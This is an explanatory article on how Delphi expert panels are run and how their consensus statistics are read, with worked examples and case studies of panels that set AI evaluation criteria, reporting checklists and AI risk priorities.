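# Delphi panels for setting AI evaluation criteria: how to run them and how to read their consensus statistics

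## What a Delphi consultation is

A Delphi consultation collects the judgement of a group of experts through several rounds of questionnaires, without the experts meeting or learning who gave which answer. After each round, the organisers send everyone a summary of the answers and ask the same questions again, so that each expert can keep or revise their answers in light of the others'. The method suits decisions for which no dataset or tested theory is available. Health researchers use it to set priorities and write clinical guidelines, as Shang (2023) describes in *Use of Delphi in health sciences research*. Developers of AI evaluations use it to decide which qualities to test in a chatbot or other AI system, how much weight to give each, and which risks to prioritise.

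The experts form the *panel*. Each thing they rate is an *item*, which may be a criterion, an indicator or a statement. A *round* is one cycle of sending out the questionnaire, collecting it and summarising the answers. Ratings usually go on a *Likert scale*, a short set of ordered options such as 1 for "not important" up to 5 for "very important", though some scales are longer. *Sample size in multistakeholder Delphi surveys* (Manyara, Purvis and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed three large health studies whose participants had rated 22, 77 and 88 items on scales of nine or ten points.

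### Origins at RAND

The Delphi method came out of Cold War research at the RAND Corporation, a Californian institute that worked for the US Air Force. RAND staff had already studied how to pool the predictions of individual experts. According to Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, he and Olaf Helmer added repeated questioning with controlled feedback between rounds in 1953. Linstone and Turoff (1975), in a handbook also titled *The Delphi Method*, write that the first experts were asked to take the view of a Soviet planner, choose the best set of US industrial targets, and estimate how many atomic bombs would cut US munitions output by a given amount.

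According to the German news site heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, seven experts took part, four of them economists. Their first anonymous estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs, and later rounds narrowed the range to between 167 and 360. RAND kept the work secret for a decade. Dalkey and Helmer's 1963 account, *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, gives the aim as "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts".

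Linstone and Turoff point out that the alternative to asking seven people was a costly collection of data and a computer model almost too large for the machines of the early 1950s, and that guesses about Soviet intelligence and policy would still have dominated the model's results. Delphi came into wider use after a 1964 RAND study by Theodore Gordon and Helmer, in which panels suggested future developments in six fields, from automation to weapon systems, and then estimated the year by which each had an even chance of having happened. By 1969, Dalkey estimated that well over a hundred studies were finished, under way or planned. He thought the name somewhat misleading because the procedure had little in common with an oracle.

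### The four features

Shang lists four features that any Delphi should have: anonymity, iteration, controlled feedback and a statistical summary of the group's view. Dalkey counted three, because he treated iteration and feedback as one. He justified the features by pointing to faults that psychologists had found in committees.

In a committee, the person who talks most sways the result, and Dalkey saw very little correlation between how much people talked and how much they knew. Anonymity weakens that influence. Experts answer separately, and their answers circulate without names, although the organisers usually know who wrote what. Iteration means the same items go out at least twice, so experts can change an answer without backing down in front of colleagues. Feedback is "controlled" because the organisers choose what goes back to the panel, typically the median (the middle rating when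 all are put in order) and the quartiles (which mark off the middle half of the ratings), sometimes with written reasons. This keeps out what Dalkey called noise, the part of committee talk that serves personal or group interests rather than the problem.

The last feature is that the organisers define the group's view as an aggregate of the final answers, such as their median. Nobody has to sign an agreed text, so there is less pressure to conform, and the aggregate still includes the answers of experts who disagree to the end.

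### One item through two rounds

Suppose ten experts, A to J, are helping to decide what to test in a chatbot for the general public. One item on their questionnaire reads "The chatbot admits uncertainty". Each expert rates the item's importance from 1 to 5 and can add comments. The ratings below are invented.

| Expert | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
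| Round 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Round 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

In round one, the median rating is 4 and the mean is 4.0. The quartiles, taken as the medians of the lower five and upper five ratings, are 3 and 5. Seven of the ten experts chose 4 or 5. J, who chose 2, comments that a chatbot could satisfy the item without helping anybody by expressing doubt about every answer.

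The second questionnaire repeats the item word for word and shows each expert their own earlier rating, the panel's median and quartiles, and J's comment without J's name. Only J's rating lies outside the interquartile range, the span between the two quartiles. In the early RAND procedure, which Helmer-Hirschberg (1967) explains in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, the organisers invited anyone whose answer fell outside that range to defend or re-evaluate it.

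Three ratings change. D, half persuaded by J's comment, drops from 5 to 4, while H and I rise from 3 to 4. J stays at 2. The median is still 4 and the mean has risen slightly to 4.1, but the quartiles are now 4 and 5, and nine of the ten experts chose 4 or 5. If the organisers had defined consensus as at least 80% of the panel choosing 4 or 5, the item would have failed in round one and passed in round two because two people each moved by one point. We cannot tell from the figures whether H and I learned something or merely preferred not to stand apart from the group.

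J's objection also remains unresolved. The organisers could address it by rewording the item, perhaps to "The chatbot's stated confidence matches how often it is right". But that would be a new item, so its ratings could not be compared with those from round one.

### Consensus, stability and correctness

*Consensus* means that the experts' ratings in a given round are close enough together to satisfy a rule, which the organisers should fix in advance. *Stability* means that the answers barely change from one round to the next. A panel can have either without the other. If five experts rate an item 5 and five rate it 1, and all ten give the same ratings in the next round, their answers are stable but there is no consensus. Another round would be wasted effort, because the split is itself the finding. Ten experts may also reach consensus in round two after half of them have moved their ratings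 by two or three points, and then nobody can say how they would rate the item in a third round.

*Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (2001) gives the standard definition, in which rounds continue until the answers show some stability. Many studies stop sooner, and a two-round study has only one change in answers to examine.

Consensus can also appear without anybody changing an answer. Linstone and Turoff write that a Delphi commonly fails because its organisers leave disagreements unexplored, so discouraged dissenters drop out and an "artificial consensus" results. If J had not returned the second questionnaire, every remaining expert would have rated the item 4 or 5, and the organisers could have reported 100% agreement.

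Whether a panel's answer is correct is a separate question. Nobody has been able to check the estimate of 167 to 360 bombs, so in 1968 Dalkey's team at RAND tested the method with panels of university students on questions with known answers, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. After feedback, individual answers moved much closer to the centre of the group. The group median became more accurate more often than not, but the overall gain was small.

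He also tested whether closer agreement meant a more accurate answer. For individual questions, the correlation between the spread of the answers and the error of the median was only 0.26. The link was much clearer when he averaged the error over questions with a similar spread, and the average error rose linearly with the spread. So agreement carries some information about accuracy across many questions but little about any single one. The errors were also larger than they would have been if the students' guesses had scattered at random around the truth. The guesses tended to err in the same direction, and a panel that shares a bias can agree closely on a wrong number.

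Dalkey's experiments all concerned facts, such as the number of telephones in Africa, whereas how important it is for a chatbot to admit uncertainty is a value judgement. He thought that ratings of value could still be meaningful if they passed three tests. The answers should not be spread evenly over the scale or clustered at both ends, they should converge after feedback, and two similar groups should reach similar judgements. In 1969 he had not yet run these tests, and he mentioned some evidence that personal value judgements converge very little. Convergence is the weakest test, because a wish to conform can produce it just as well. Agreement between separate panels is stronger evidence. If a second, equally qualified panel would have rated the items differently, the first result mostly reflects who happened to be on the panel.

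### Classic, modified, ranking and policy Delphi

In the first round of a classic Delphi, the organisers ask the panel an open question, such as "What should we test in a public chatbot?". They turn the replies into items, which the panel rates over the following rounds. Two to three rounds are typical, according to Shang.

Shang found that researchers apply the looser label "modified Delphi" to almost any departure from the classic form. Often the organisers draw up the items beforehand from interviews, a workshop or the literature. According to *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, a structured first round is the most common arrangement, so readers learn very little from the label unless the organisers explain what they modified.

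In a ranking Delphi, the experts order the items by importance to produce a list of priorities. Organisers commonly report how much the experts agree on the order using Kendall's W, a number from 0 to 1.

Organisers use a policy Delphi to set out the options on a contested question. They look for disagreement and the reasons behind it, and they do not need the panel to agree at the end.

### Surveys, committees and Delphi panels

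*From Opinions to Outcomes* (Ramadurai, Herasevich and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a one-off survey, which takes a large sample of a population at a single moment, with a Delphi, which relies on a small, knowledgeable and diverse group. The organisers of a Delphi choose their experts deliberately and don't claim that the panel is representative. "90% agreement" in the example above therefore means that nine particular people agreed. It doesn't estimate how many specialists in general would agree, so a survey's margin of error doesn't apply. The second-round ratings are also not independent opinions, because every expert had seen a summary of the others'.

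In *Delphi Assessment*, a RAND critique of a method RAND invented, Sackman (1974) considered such departures from the standards of social research damning. He judged the conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and wanted to replace it with rigorous questionnaire techniques. His complaint about uneven practice still holds. Nearly fifty years later, Shang describes large variation in how researchers run Delphis and little guidance for them. But a better questionnaire would not by itself let experts answer one another's reasons, which is the purpose of the repeated rounds.

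Dalkey compared group discussion with repeated questionnaires. Ten graduate students, in two groups of five, answered twenty factual questions, each group taking half of them by discussion and half by four rounds of questionnaires. The questionnaire median was closer to the truth on 13 questions and the discussion group's consensus on 7. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in four, and Dalkey conceded that the result was not significant by itself, although a test on ranks did favour the questionnaires. In a second experiment, 23 people first saw the group's median and quartiles, then discussed the questions in twos and threes. Feedback improved 8 group answers and worsened 4, while discussion improved 9 and worsened 8. Dalkey concluded most firmly only that discussion showed no advantage over pooling the answers statistically. Both experiments used small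 groups of students estimating facts, so they don't show whether a committee would choose worse evaluation criteria than a Delphi panel.

A Delphi also has drawbacks. Participants can't hear each other's tone of voice or see gestures, as Linstone and Turoff note, and two rounds may take two to six months, according to Shang. The nominal group technique is a compromise, a structured meeting in which participants put forward ideas in turn, discuss them and rank them. It usually settles a question in under two hours, but participants are not anonymous.

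### Why evaluators of AI use it

In some AI tests, the criterion follows from the task, such as whether a program that adds numbers gives the right sum. In other cases, evaluators could derive criteria from outcomes. With good records of which chatbot answers had harmed patients, they could find the qualities that separated harmful answers from safe ones and estimate how much each quality mattered.

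For many qualities worth testing, nobody has such records. An evaluator can count how often a chatbot expresses doubt and compare its stated confidence with its error rate. But these measurements can't determine whether the evaluation should include admitting uncertainty at all, or whether it should count twice as much as politeness. Answers to such questions are what Dalkey called opinion, beliefs that have some basis but too little to count as knowledge.

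Doctors, lawyers, software engineers and members of the public may all have a stake in how a medical chatbot behaves, but they seldom work together. Linstone and Turoff say that this situation, where contributors have diverse backgrounds and no history of adequate communication, calls for a Delphi.

Dalkey also counted reassurance among the method's benefits, because a systematic procedure gives the results an air of objectivity that, he wrote, "may or may not be spurious". An evaluator who publishes a panel's weights to three decimal places gives them the same air of objectivity, whether or not a second panel would have reached similar figures.

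## What Delphi panels have decided about AI evaluation and safety

Organisers have used Delphi panels to write checklists for reporting AI studies, choose test criteria and metrics, rank the risks of AI and compare policy options. Most published Delphi studies on AI concern a single sector such as health care, education or manufacturing, as Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues point out in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025). Organisers set very different thresholds for agreement, and some studies that resemble a Delphi have only one round of voting.

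### Checklists for reporting a study

A reporting checklist lists what researchers should disclose when they publish, so that readers can judge the study and other teams can repeat it. It doesn't set performance requirements. *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (2026) covers medical studies that use foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Researchers who follow it report which model they used, how they worded their prompts, and settings such as the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary from run to run. They also assess whether their test questions might have been in the model's training data.

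A three-person steering committee drafted the items from existing guidelines and other literature, and deposited the voting rules in a public archive before recruiting anyone. It invited 55 experts, of whom 54 voted in both rounds. For each item the panelists chose "keep as is", "keep with modification", "remove" or "unsure". An item stayed if at least 75% chose one of the two "keep" options. If a third or more of those votes were for "keep with modification", the committee revised the item and put it to the panel again.

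All 39 draft items passed in the first round, but three needed rewording, and the committee split one of those in two. The four resulting items and nine new proposals went to the second round, where all 13 passed. After some merging and splitting, the final checklist has 44 items in six sections.

The panel never voted an item out, and the 75% rule never affected the outcome. The draft may have been good, but the vote also gave panelists little reason to refuse an item. They didn't have to choose between items, and the work of an extra disclosure falls mostly on people writing later papers. The panel did influence the checklist's wording and what was added to it. It was also a fairly narrow group. In the REFINE team as a whole, 68% worked on AI in radiology and 51% were based in Germany or the United States. The organisers concede that they may have missed reporting needs outside medical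 imaging, and they did not test the checklist on outside users before releasing it.

### Criteria and metrics for testing a system

Panels that choose test criteria have a harder job, because every extra criterion takes the tester time and may displace another. *The IMPACT framework for evaluating generative AI in critical care* (Yeh, Shih and colleagues, 2026) presents criteria for judging the advice that generative AI gives to doctors in intensive care. The usual automatic metrics measure how closely a model's text resembles a reference text, so they can miss clinically unsound advice. The IMPACT framework has six domains (integration, mastery, precision, applicability, comprehensiveness and timeliness), each divided into subitems such as accuracy of content.

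In November 2025, 58 panelists reviewed the draft, and 42 of them voted in December. To stay, an item needed at least 70% of voters (30 of the 42) to call it necessary and at least 80% to call it quite or highly relevant. A missing rating counted against the item. All six domains and 21 of the 24 subitems passed.

The three failed subitems narrowly missed the bar of 30 "necessary" votes. "Next-step planning" had 29, "mechanistic understanding" 28 and "alternative options" 27. Yeh and colleagues calculated that 28 votes would have been enough to rule out chance, so the first two would have passed that looser test of necessity. The steering committee also cited overlap with other subitems as a reason for dropping the three.

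The eight members of that committee supervised the framework and also voted on it. When Yeh and colleagues removed the committee's votes, every retained item still passed on necessity, but two subitems fell to 0.79 on relevance, below the 0.80 cutoff. The result is also limited because 25 of the 42 voters came from Taiwan, where the project began.

IMPACT had a single voting round, so it is not a Delphi in the strict sense. Panelists saw the totals afterwards and could comment on the wording, but could not change their votes.

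Robertshaw, Barnes and colleagues (2026) ran repeated Delphi rounds for *A Position Statement on Endovascular Models and Effectiveness Metrics for Mechanical Thrombectomy*. In a mechanical thrombectomy, a doctor threads a thin tube through the blood vessels to remove a clot blocking blood flow to the brain. Engineers are developing robots, some with AI assistance, to steer the instruments. The START taskforce, which produced the statement, wanted common standards for testing these robots because teams' test set-ups and metrics were too different to compare.

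All 22 panel members completed the three rounds, held in May, July and September 2024. An item passed when 80% agreed, and the organisers then removed it from the questionnaire. They sent the other items back to the panel with the current percentage of agreement. The panel considered four test environments: computer simulations, physical models of blood vessels, human cadavers and live animals. For the first three it chose navigation metrics, including procedure time, handling errors and the force of the instruments on the vessel walls. Every panelist who gave an opinion endorsed the success rate. For tests in living bodies the panel chose clinical outcomes, such as how well blood flow returns and whether a vessel is perforated.

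Some of these percentages are based on very few people. Robertshaw and colleagues excluded "unsure" answers from the calculation for each item, which is reasonable for a mixed panel, since a robotics engineer may have no view on a clinical score. But the 82% agreement on one measure of restored blood flow comes from nine of eleven people, in a panel of 22. If the organisers had counted "unsure" against an item, as Yeh and colleagues did with missing ratings, agreement would have been 41% and the measure would have failed. A reader who sees "22 experts" and "80%" will assume that at least 18 people agreed.

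Another drawback of removing items once they passed is that nobody rated them again, so the study cannot show whether agreement on them was stable.

The published advice also differs from the votes in places. The panel wanted simulated blood flow and a simulated pulse even in computer models, but the position statement recommends that researchers with limited means begin with something simpler, because such features are expensive and might hold back a young field. The panel did not class patient safety as a risk to the success of AI navigation, yet the statement treats safety as the most important consideration. These changes may well be improvements, but anyone who wants to know what the panel decided has to read its results as well as the recommendations.

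Nearly all the panelists had attended a meeting on AI and robotics for this procedure, and by the end 86% supported fully autonomous robots. A panel recruited this way is well placed to say how such robots should be tested, but its support for the technology is much weaker evidence.

In a Korean Delphi on language models in health care, 52 of 84 items passed (62%), compared with 88% of the subitems in IMPACT and every item in REFINE. These rates don't show which panel was strictest, because they also depend on the consensus rule and on how much weak material was in the draft. A long draft with many rejections may even be the better sign, since the panel had something to choose from. Other panels have produced index systems of criteria, including one for health chatbots.

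### Ranking the risks: the 272-expert study

The largest of these consultations, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), covered risks rather than tests. A team based mainly at MIT and the University of Queensland published it in June 2026. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the work and reviewed the design. The items were 24 categories of risk from MIT's AI Risk Repository, which condenses 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. The categories range from toxic content and loss of privacy to AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones.

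Saeri and colleagues recruited experts through emails to a database of conference attendees, authors and referrals; nominations by participants; a public self-nomination form; and outreach through professional networks. They could track responses only for the first two methods, where 163 of 826 invited experts (20%) completed the survey. There is no response rate for the whole panel because nobody knows how many people saw the public form and ignored it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do.

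Panelists needed at least two years in a relevant role or at least three substantive research contributions on AI governance and risk. Of the 272 who qualified, 269 met the first condition and 228 met both. They came from 37 countries, but 79% of those whose region is known were in North America or Europe. The largest group came from universities. Nine panelists worked for frontier AI companies, which develop the most advanced general models, and twelve worked for governments.

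The first round ran in September 2025, the second in October and the third in November. Panelists rated only the risks they considered themselves knowledgeable about, so the number of raters ranges from 34 of the 272 panelists for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. All panelists could also name up to three top concerns in a separate question.

Between rounds, panelists saw charts of the group's answers and a summary of the written comments, produced with help from a language model. They could also open the comments themselves, with names removed. The questionnaire came with each person's earlier answers filled in, which saves effort but makes leaving an answer alone the easiest choice. Unchanged answers are therefore weaker evidence of settled opinion than they would be on a blank form. In all, 214 people (79%) finished the three rounds, and those who left may have held different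 views from those who stayed.

Saeri and colleagues set no consensus threshold for severity and report averages instead. For each risk, panelists imagined the five years to 2030 and divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once for "business as usual", in which governments and organisations add no new AI-specific measures, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make cost-effective efforts. The researchers argue that asking for a single level would have hidden each expert's uncertainty, and that standard consensus rules don't suit whole distributions.

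This is a sensible choice, but it changes what the figures mean. An average probability can be high without much agreement. If 90 experts put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and 10 put it at 80%, the average is 12.5%, although nine out of ten gave a much lower number. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts diverged sharply on how much probability to give to catastrophic outcomes.

The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity on the scale from 1 to 5. "Dangerous capabilities" means abilities such as deception or cyber-offence that could cause mass harm, whether through misuse or accident. The brackets show 95% intervals, which the team calculated by resampling.

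| Risk | Raters | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | between 5% and 10% |

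The top five risks were within 0.05 points of each other, and different people rated each one, so their order means little. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had an average estimated chance of catastrophe of at least 10%. With mitigations, five stayed above 10%: the three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment (a single risk). All 24 stayed at 5% or more.

MIT's web page for *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives as its headline finding that 18 risk domains "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes. The paper more cautiously describes the numbers as summaries of expert belief rather than calibrated frequencies, and 10% as a reference level rather than an objective threshold. The estimates also depend on the definition of "catastrophic", which covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or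 a harm such as the global collapse of democracy. A panelist who thought mainly of money and one who thought mainly of deaths could give the same risk very different probabilities even if they agreed about what was likely to happen.

Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower probabilities, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for far larger catastrophes, such as 800 million deaths. The definitions differ too much to say how much of the gap is due to the experts. Saeri and colleagues note that subject experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting.

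One of the 24 items, on risks to the welfare of AI systems, also did not work as a question. The severity scale had no column for harm to an AI system, and the panelists' comments showed that they had interpreted the item in different ways. Saeri and colleagues left it out of the main charts and warned against reading its low ratings as a judgement that the risk is unimportant. The phrase "all 24 risks" still includes it.

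**Top concerns.** When all the panelists picked up to three risks each, the most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of panelists), power centralization (23.5%), and disinformation and influence (22.1%). Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on this list but twentieth by severity. The respondents and the question both differed between the two lists, so an evaluator using either ranking should decide which question fits their decision.

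The panel also rated how vulnerable seven types of actor are to each risk, and how responsible each is for addressing it. It rated AI users and the people affected by AI decisions the most vulnerable, with medians of 4 or 5 on nearly every risk, and providers of computing power and data the least, with a median of 2 on most risks. The panel gave most responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. It rated information, finance and national security the most exposed of 14 economic sectors.

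The paper gives three versions of the consensus rule for these ratings. In the methods section, an item reaches consensus if at least 90% of ratings are within one point of the median and more than 60% equal the median. In the supplement, the second threshold is more than 50%. The chart captions mention only the 90% condition. If a third of the raters choose 3, a third 4 and a third 5, the median is 4 and every rating is within one point of it, so the item reaches consensus under the captions' version but not under the other two. In the supplement, Saeri and colleagues say they considered it too relaxed to call such a split consensus.

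Panelists agreed most at the ends of the scale. They reached consensus on 81% of the actor ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree on who is most exposed and are less sure about the actors in the middle.

Part of this gap may come from the rule. If the median is 5, the top of the scale, more than half of the raters must have chosen 5, so the requirement of more than 50% on the median is met automatically. If the median is 3, ratings can spread out on both sides and only a small share may be exactly 3. The 90% condition is easier to meet in the middle of the scale, where it allows 2, 3 and 4, than at the top, where it allows only 4 and 5. If the team applied the 90% condition alone, the middle ratings failed an easier test and the disagreement there is real. If it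 also required a majority on the median, the rule accounts for some of the gap.

Saeri and colleagues observe that the remaining disagreements also differ in kind. Better evidence could settle who is exposed to a risk, which is largely a question of fact. It won't settle whether a company that rents out computing power should be responsible for what its customers' AI systems do, because that is largely a question of values.

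The 166 respondents to an Oxford survey on thresholds for advanced AI answered once and received no feedback. Their answers are therefore independent of one another, but respondents who misread a question or overlooked an argument had no chance to correct their answers. A Delphi can provide both independent and revised answers if its organisers publish the first-round results alongside the last, because first-round answers come before any feedback.

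### Comparing policy options

Ojanen and colleagues, of the think tank Demos Helsinki, used a policy Delphi to examine how the European Union might govern AI. They published the study in December 2025 but ran the questionnaires in 2024, inviting 203 experts from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions that April. Only 22 answered the first round and 19 the second. Twelve people answered both, so the panel of 29 was two overlapping groups. Two respondents in the first round and one in the second came from industry.

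The procedure was also looser than in an ordinary Delphi. The second questionnaire contained new questions about concrete policies and mentioned the first round's results only in general terms. The organisers considered this acceptable in a policy Delphi, which doesn't aim at agreement. They also let newcomers join. Since nobody rated the same item twice, the study can't show whether hearing other people's reasons changed anyone's mind.

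Its most useful result is the gap between what the panel wanted and what it expected. In the first round, 86% of respondents thought it desirable to have robust global institutions for AI governance by the end of the decade, but only 28% thought it likely. Greater citizen participation showed a similar gap. In the second round, 84% rated sufficient resources for enforcement as important for keeping EU regulation up to date, a larger share than chose the AI Act's technology-neutral wording or its risk-based approach. 80% disagreed that the EU should keep relying on industry self-regulation, but only one respondent came from industry, and including more might have changed the result.

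The organisers added the shares of the two neighbouring answers that together attracted the most people, and graded agreement as high above 80%, medium above 70% and low above 60%. These grades need careful reading because one of the two answers can be "neutral". On whether safety concerns would lead to severe restrictions on ever larger models, 41% answered "unlikely" and 41% "neutral", which the table lists as high consensus. On regulating chips and computing power, 58% agreed, which the table lists as no consensus. If one more of the 19 respondents had agreed, the label would have been "low".

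### Safety institutes, laboratories and standards bodies

There appears to be no published Delphi in which an AI safety institute, a frontier AI laboratory or a formal standards body decided how to evaluate frontier models, though these organisations may have run one privately. The closest public connection is through individuals in the MIT risk study. MIT lists safety experts at the British and Korean AI safety institutes among the people consulted, and nine panelists worked at frontier companies. The panel ranked risks and was not asked which tests a model should pass before release.

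The Taiwan Society of Emergency and Critical Care Medicine made IMPACT an official task of its research committee, and two societies of specialists who treat stroke through the blood vessels endorsed the START statement. This support gives the criteria some standing with doctors, but developers don't have to follow either document.

### How fast the criteria age

Organisers need time to analyse the answers, write them up and get them through peer review, and AI systems keep changing in the meantime.

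| Consultation | When the panel answered | When the result appeared |
|---|---|---|
| START | May to September 2024 | 2026 |
| Policy Delphi | From April 2024 to the middle of the year | December 2025 |
| REFINE | Between August and December 2025 | February 2026 |
| Risk study | September to November 2025 | June 2026 |
| IMPACT | December 2025 | 2026, after acceptance in May |

AI models changed during even the quickest of these projects. The REFINE organisers used chatbots to polish the English of their article, and their acknowledgements list ChatGPT-5 and 5.2, and Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro.

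This affects some criteria more than others. "Accuracy of content" in IMPACT and "success rate" in START will still make sense for future systems. Criteria tied to how current products work are more likely to become outdated. If developers stopped letting users set the temperature, for instance, researchers would have nothing to report for that item. REFINE lets researchers answer "not applicable", which handles some of these changes but doesn't help with new features that the panel never considered. However, the durable criteria are also the vague ones. "Accuracy of content" may last for decades, but two testers can easily disagree about whether an answer meets it.

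Risk ratings can also become outdated because they depend on assumptions about the rest of the world. In the business-as-usual scenario, experts had to assume that organisations would continue their existing practices, which in late 2025 still included Anthropic's promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026, as Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Saeri and colleagues cite press coverage of the change, but their panel had already finished voting. The team had revised the severity scale even earlier. It raised the financial threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion after pilot testers found the original too low, because some of the listed harms already cost more than $10 billion a year.

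Some of the panelists' reasons can also go out of date. In the comments on misaligned AI, one expert expected that by 2030 frontier models could complete engineering tasks of 40 to 80 hours on their own. If models reach that point sooner, the expert's rating for the five-year period needs rechecking, even if the rest of the argument holds.

The policy Delphi questioned its panel in 2024, when the AI Act was only just being completed. In 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the EU's digital rules through the Digital Omnibus, which Ojanen and colleagues take as a sign that the EU's claim to future-proof regulation is already weakening. The AI part of the package entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The panel's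 opinions about the Act's original design are therefore somewhat less useful now. Its emphasis on resources for enforcement remains more relevant, since someone will still need to enforce the postponed duties.

The REFINE organisers plan to re-evaluate their items every two years. Most panels promise less, but two years is a long interval when the models can change between the first vote and publication. It would take less work to mark the items that depend on a particular technology when the panel first rates them, and put only those to a vote each year. Organisers could also record which systems the panelists had in mind. Without that record, a later reader can't tell whether the panel would have rated a criterion differently after seeing the current models.

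## Preparing the items, choosing the experts and running the rounds

The organisers of a Delphi panel draft the items, choose the experts and set the rules for the rounds before the first vote. These decisions can shape the result as much as the experts' opinions do. Organisers should therefore settle them in writing before inviting anyone, when they can't yet see which choices would give the result they hope for.

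### Where the items come from

An open first round lets experts name criteria that the organisers hadn't thought of, but it also produces a lot of free text. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* (Schifano and Niederberger, 2025) reports that researchers often handle such answers unsystematically, so two teams could derive different questionnaires from the same replies.

If the organisers draw the items from the literature instead, the panel can start rating at once and other researchers can repeat the search. *Extension of the Consolidated Criteria for Reporting Qualitative Research Guideline* (Fehring, Frings and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to draft a checklist this way, on the use of language models in qualitative research. The search returned 5,049 records, or 4,201 without duplicates. The team meant to extract candidate items from the relevant ones before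 any expert voted. But a literature search finds only what has been published, which is a handicap with a new kind of AI system. Interviews can fill part of the gap. For three Delphis on surgery, Brookes, Macefield and colleagues (2016) drafted the items from a literature review and patient interviews, as reported in *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback*. The organisers of a chatbot evaluation could interview users and the staff who deal with complaints.

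Suppose a team draws on published tests to draft 20 items for a chatbot evaluation. Eleven concern factual accuracy, four concern tone, three concern privacy and two concern whether the chatbot admits uncertainty. None concerns whether people come to depend on the chatbot, because the published tests examine single answers. The panel approves 16 items, and the team reports that experts agreed on the 16 qualities that matter. Dependence is missing from that list because the panel was never asked about it, not because experts judged it unimportant. The mix of items also affects the weights. If the team makes each item's weight proportional to its mean rating, and all 20 items average 4, accuracy gets 55% of the total weight even though no expert was asked whether it deserves more than half.

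Organisers can reduce both problems by having the panel weight the themes separately from the items, and by asking panellists at the start what is missing. Chalmers, Coulman and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising the Delphi survey method during core set development*, put a box for new items at the end of each section of a 97-item questionnaire. Items added this way miss the first round of ratings, though, and people who have just rated dozens of items may not have the patience to suggest more.

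### Wording a criterion so that somebody can test it

A question can contain a hidden assumption. Ramadurai and colleagues give the example of asking which intravenous fluid doctors should use for a patient in shock of unknown cause, which assumes that the patient should get fluids at all. A Delphi panel on AI has the same flaw if it asks how much empathy should count in a medical chatbot's score but the lowest option is "a little".

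"The chatbot is safe and transparent" is a poor criterion because an expert who cares only about safety can't rate it, and two testers could easily disagree about whether a chatbot meets it. A testable criterion describes a situation and a behaviour, such as "When a user describes the signs of a heart attack, the chatbot's first reply tells them to call an ambulance." A tester can write fifty such messages, send them and count the correct replies. The pass mark should be a separate item, since an expert may consider the behaviour essential but think 100% is unrealistic.

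Vague items also pass more easily, because each expert can interpret them differently. Brookes and colleagues cite interviews with participants in a Delphi on mental health care, who often had different reasons for giving the same answer. But a panel can't rate a separate item for every medical emergency. One compromise is to let the panel rate the quality ("recognises medical emergencies") with a sample test below it, and leave the full set of test messages to a smaller technical group. That group can then replace outdated tests without a new vote on the quality.

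Pilot testing catches many wording problems. The protocol for *Preferred Reporting Items for Overviews of Reviews (PRIOR)*, a checklist for reviews of other reviews, called for a trial run with five people who knew the subject but were not on the project. For AI criteria, the organisers can also give two testers the same twenty chatbot transcripts and ask which satisfy each criterion. If the testers often disagree, the wording needs work before the experts see it.

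### Who counts as an expert

Shang found no accepted definition of an expert. Researchers have judged expertise by education, years of practice, publications, membership of a professional body and even personal acquaintance.

Organisers who select experts by role, for example by requiring two years of work in a hospital pharmacy, include people who know the job but never publish. Job titles are a poor guide in a young field, though, because someone who has tested AI systems for years may be called a software engineer. Publications and released software are easier to check, but they favour academics over people who use or operate the systems. Asking experts to nominate others can reach people the organisers don't know, although people tend to nominate colleagues who think as they do. The 272-expert risk study combined all three approaches. Some organisers also ask panelists to rate their own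 expertise, which has its own problems.

A strict definition of "expert" leaves fewer candidates, who tend to resemble one another, while a loose one makes it hard to say what the panel is expert in. Neither definition removes the bias Shang describes, that people with a strong interest in the topic are more likely to take part and stay. Organisers can at least record who declined and compare their backgrounds with those of people who accepted.

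### Balancing the panel

Evaluating a medical chatbot needs machine-learning engineers, doctors, ethicists and patients. Shang recommends mixed panels because a wider range of views improves the answers, although it also makes agreement harder. If the organisers pool everybody's ratings, the result depends on how many people are in each group, as Williamson, Altman and colleagues (2017) warn in *The COMET Handbook*, a guide to choosing standard outcomes for medical trials.

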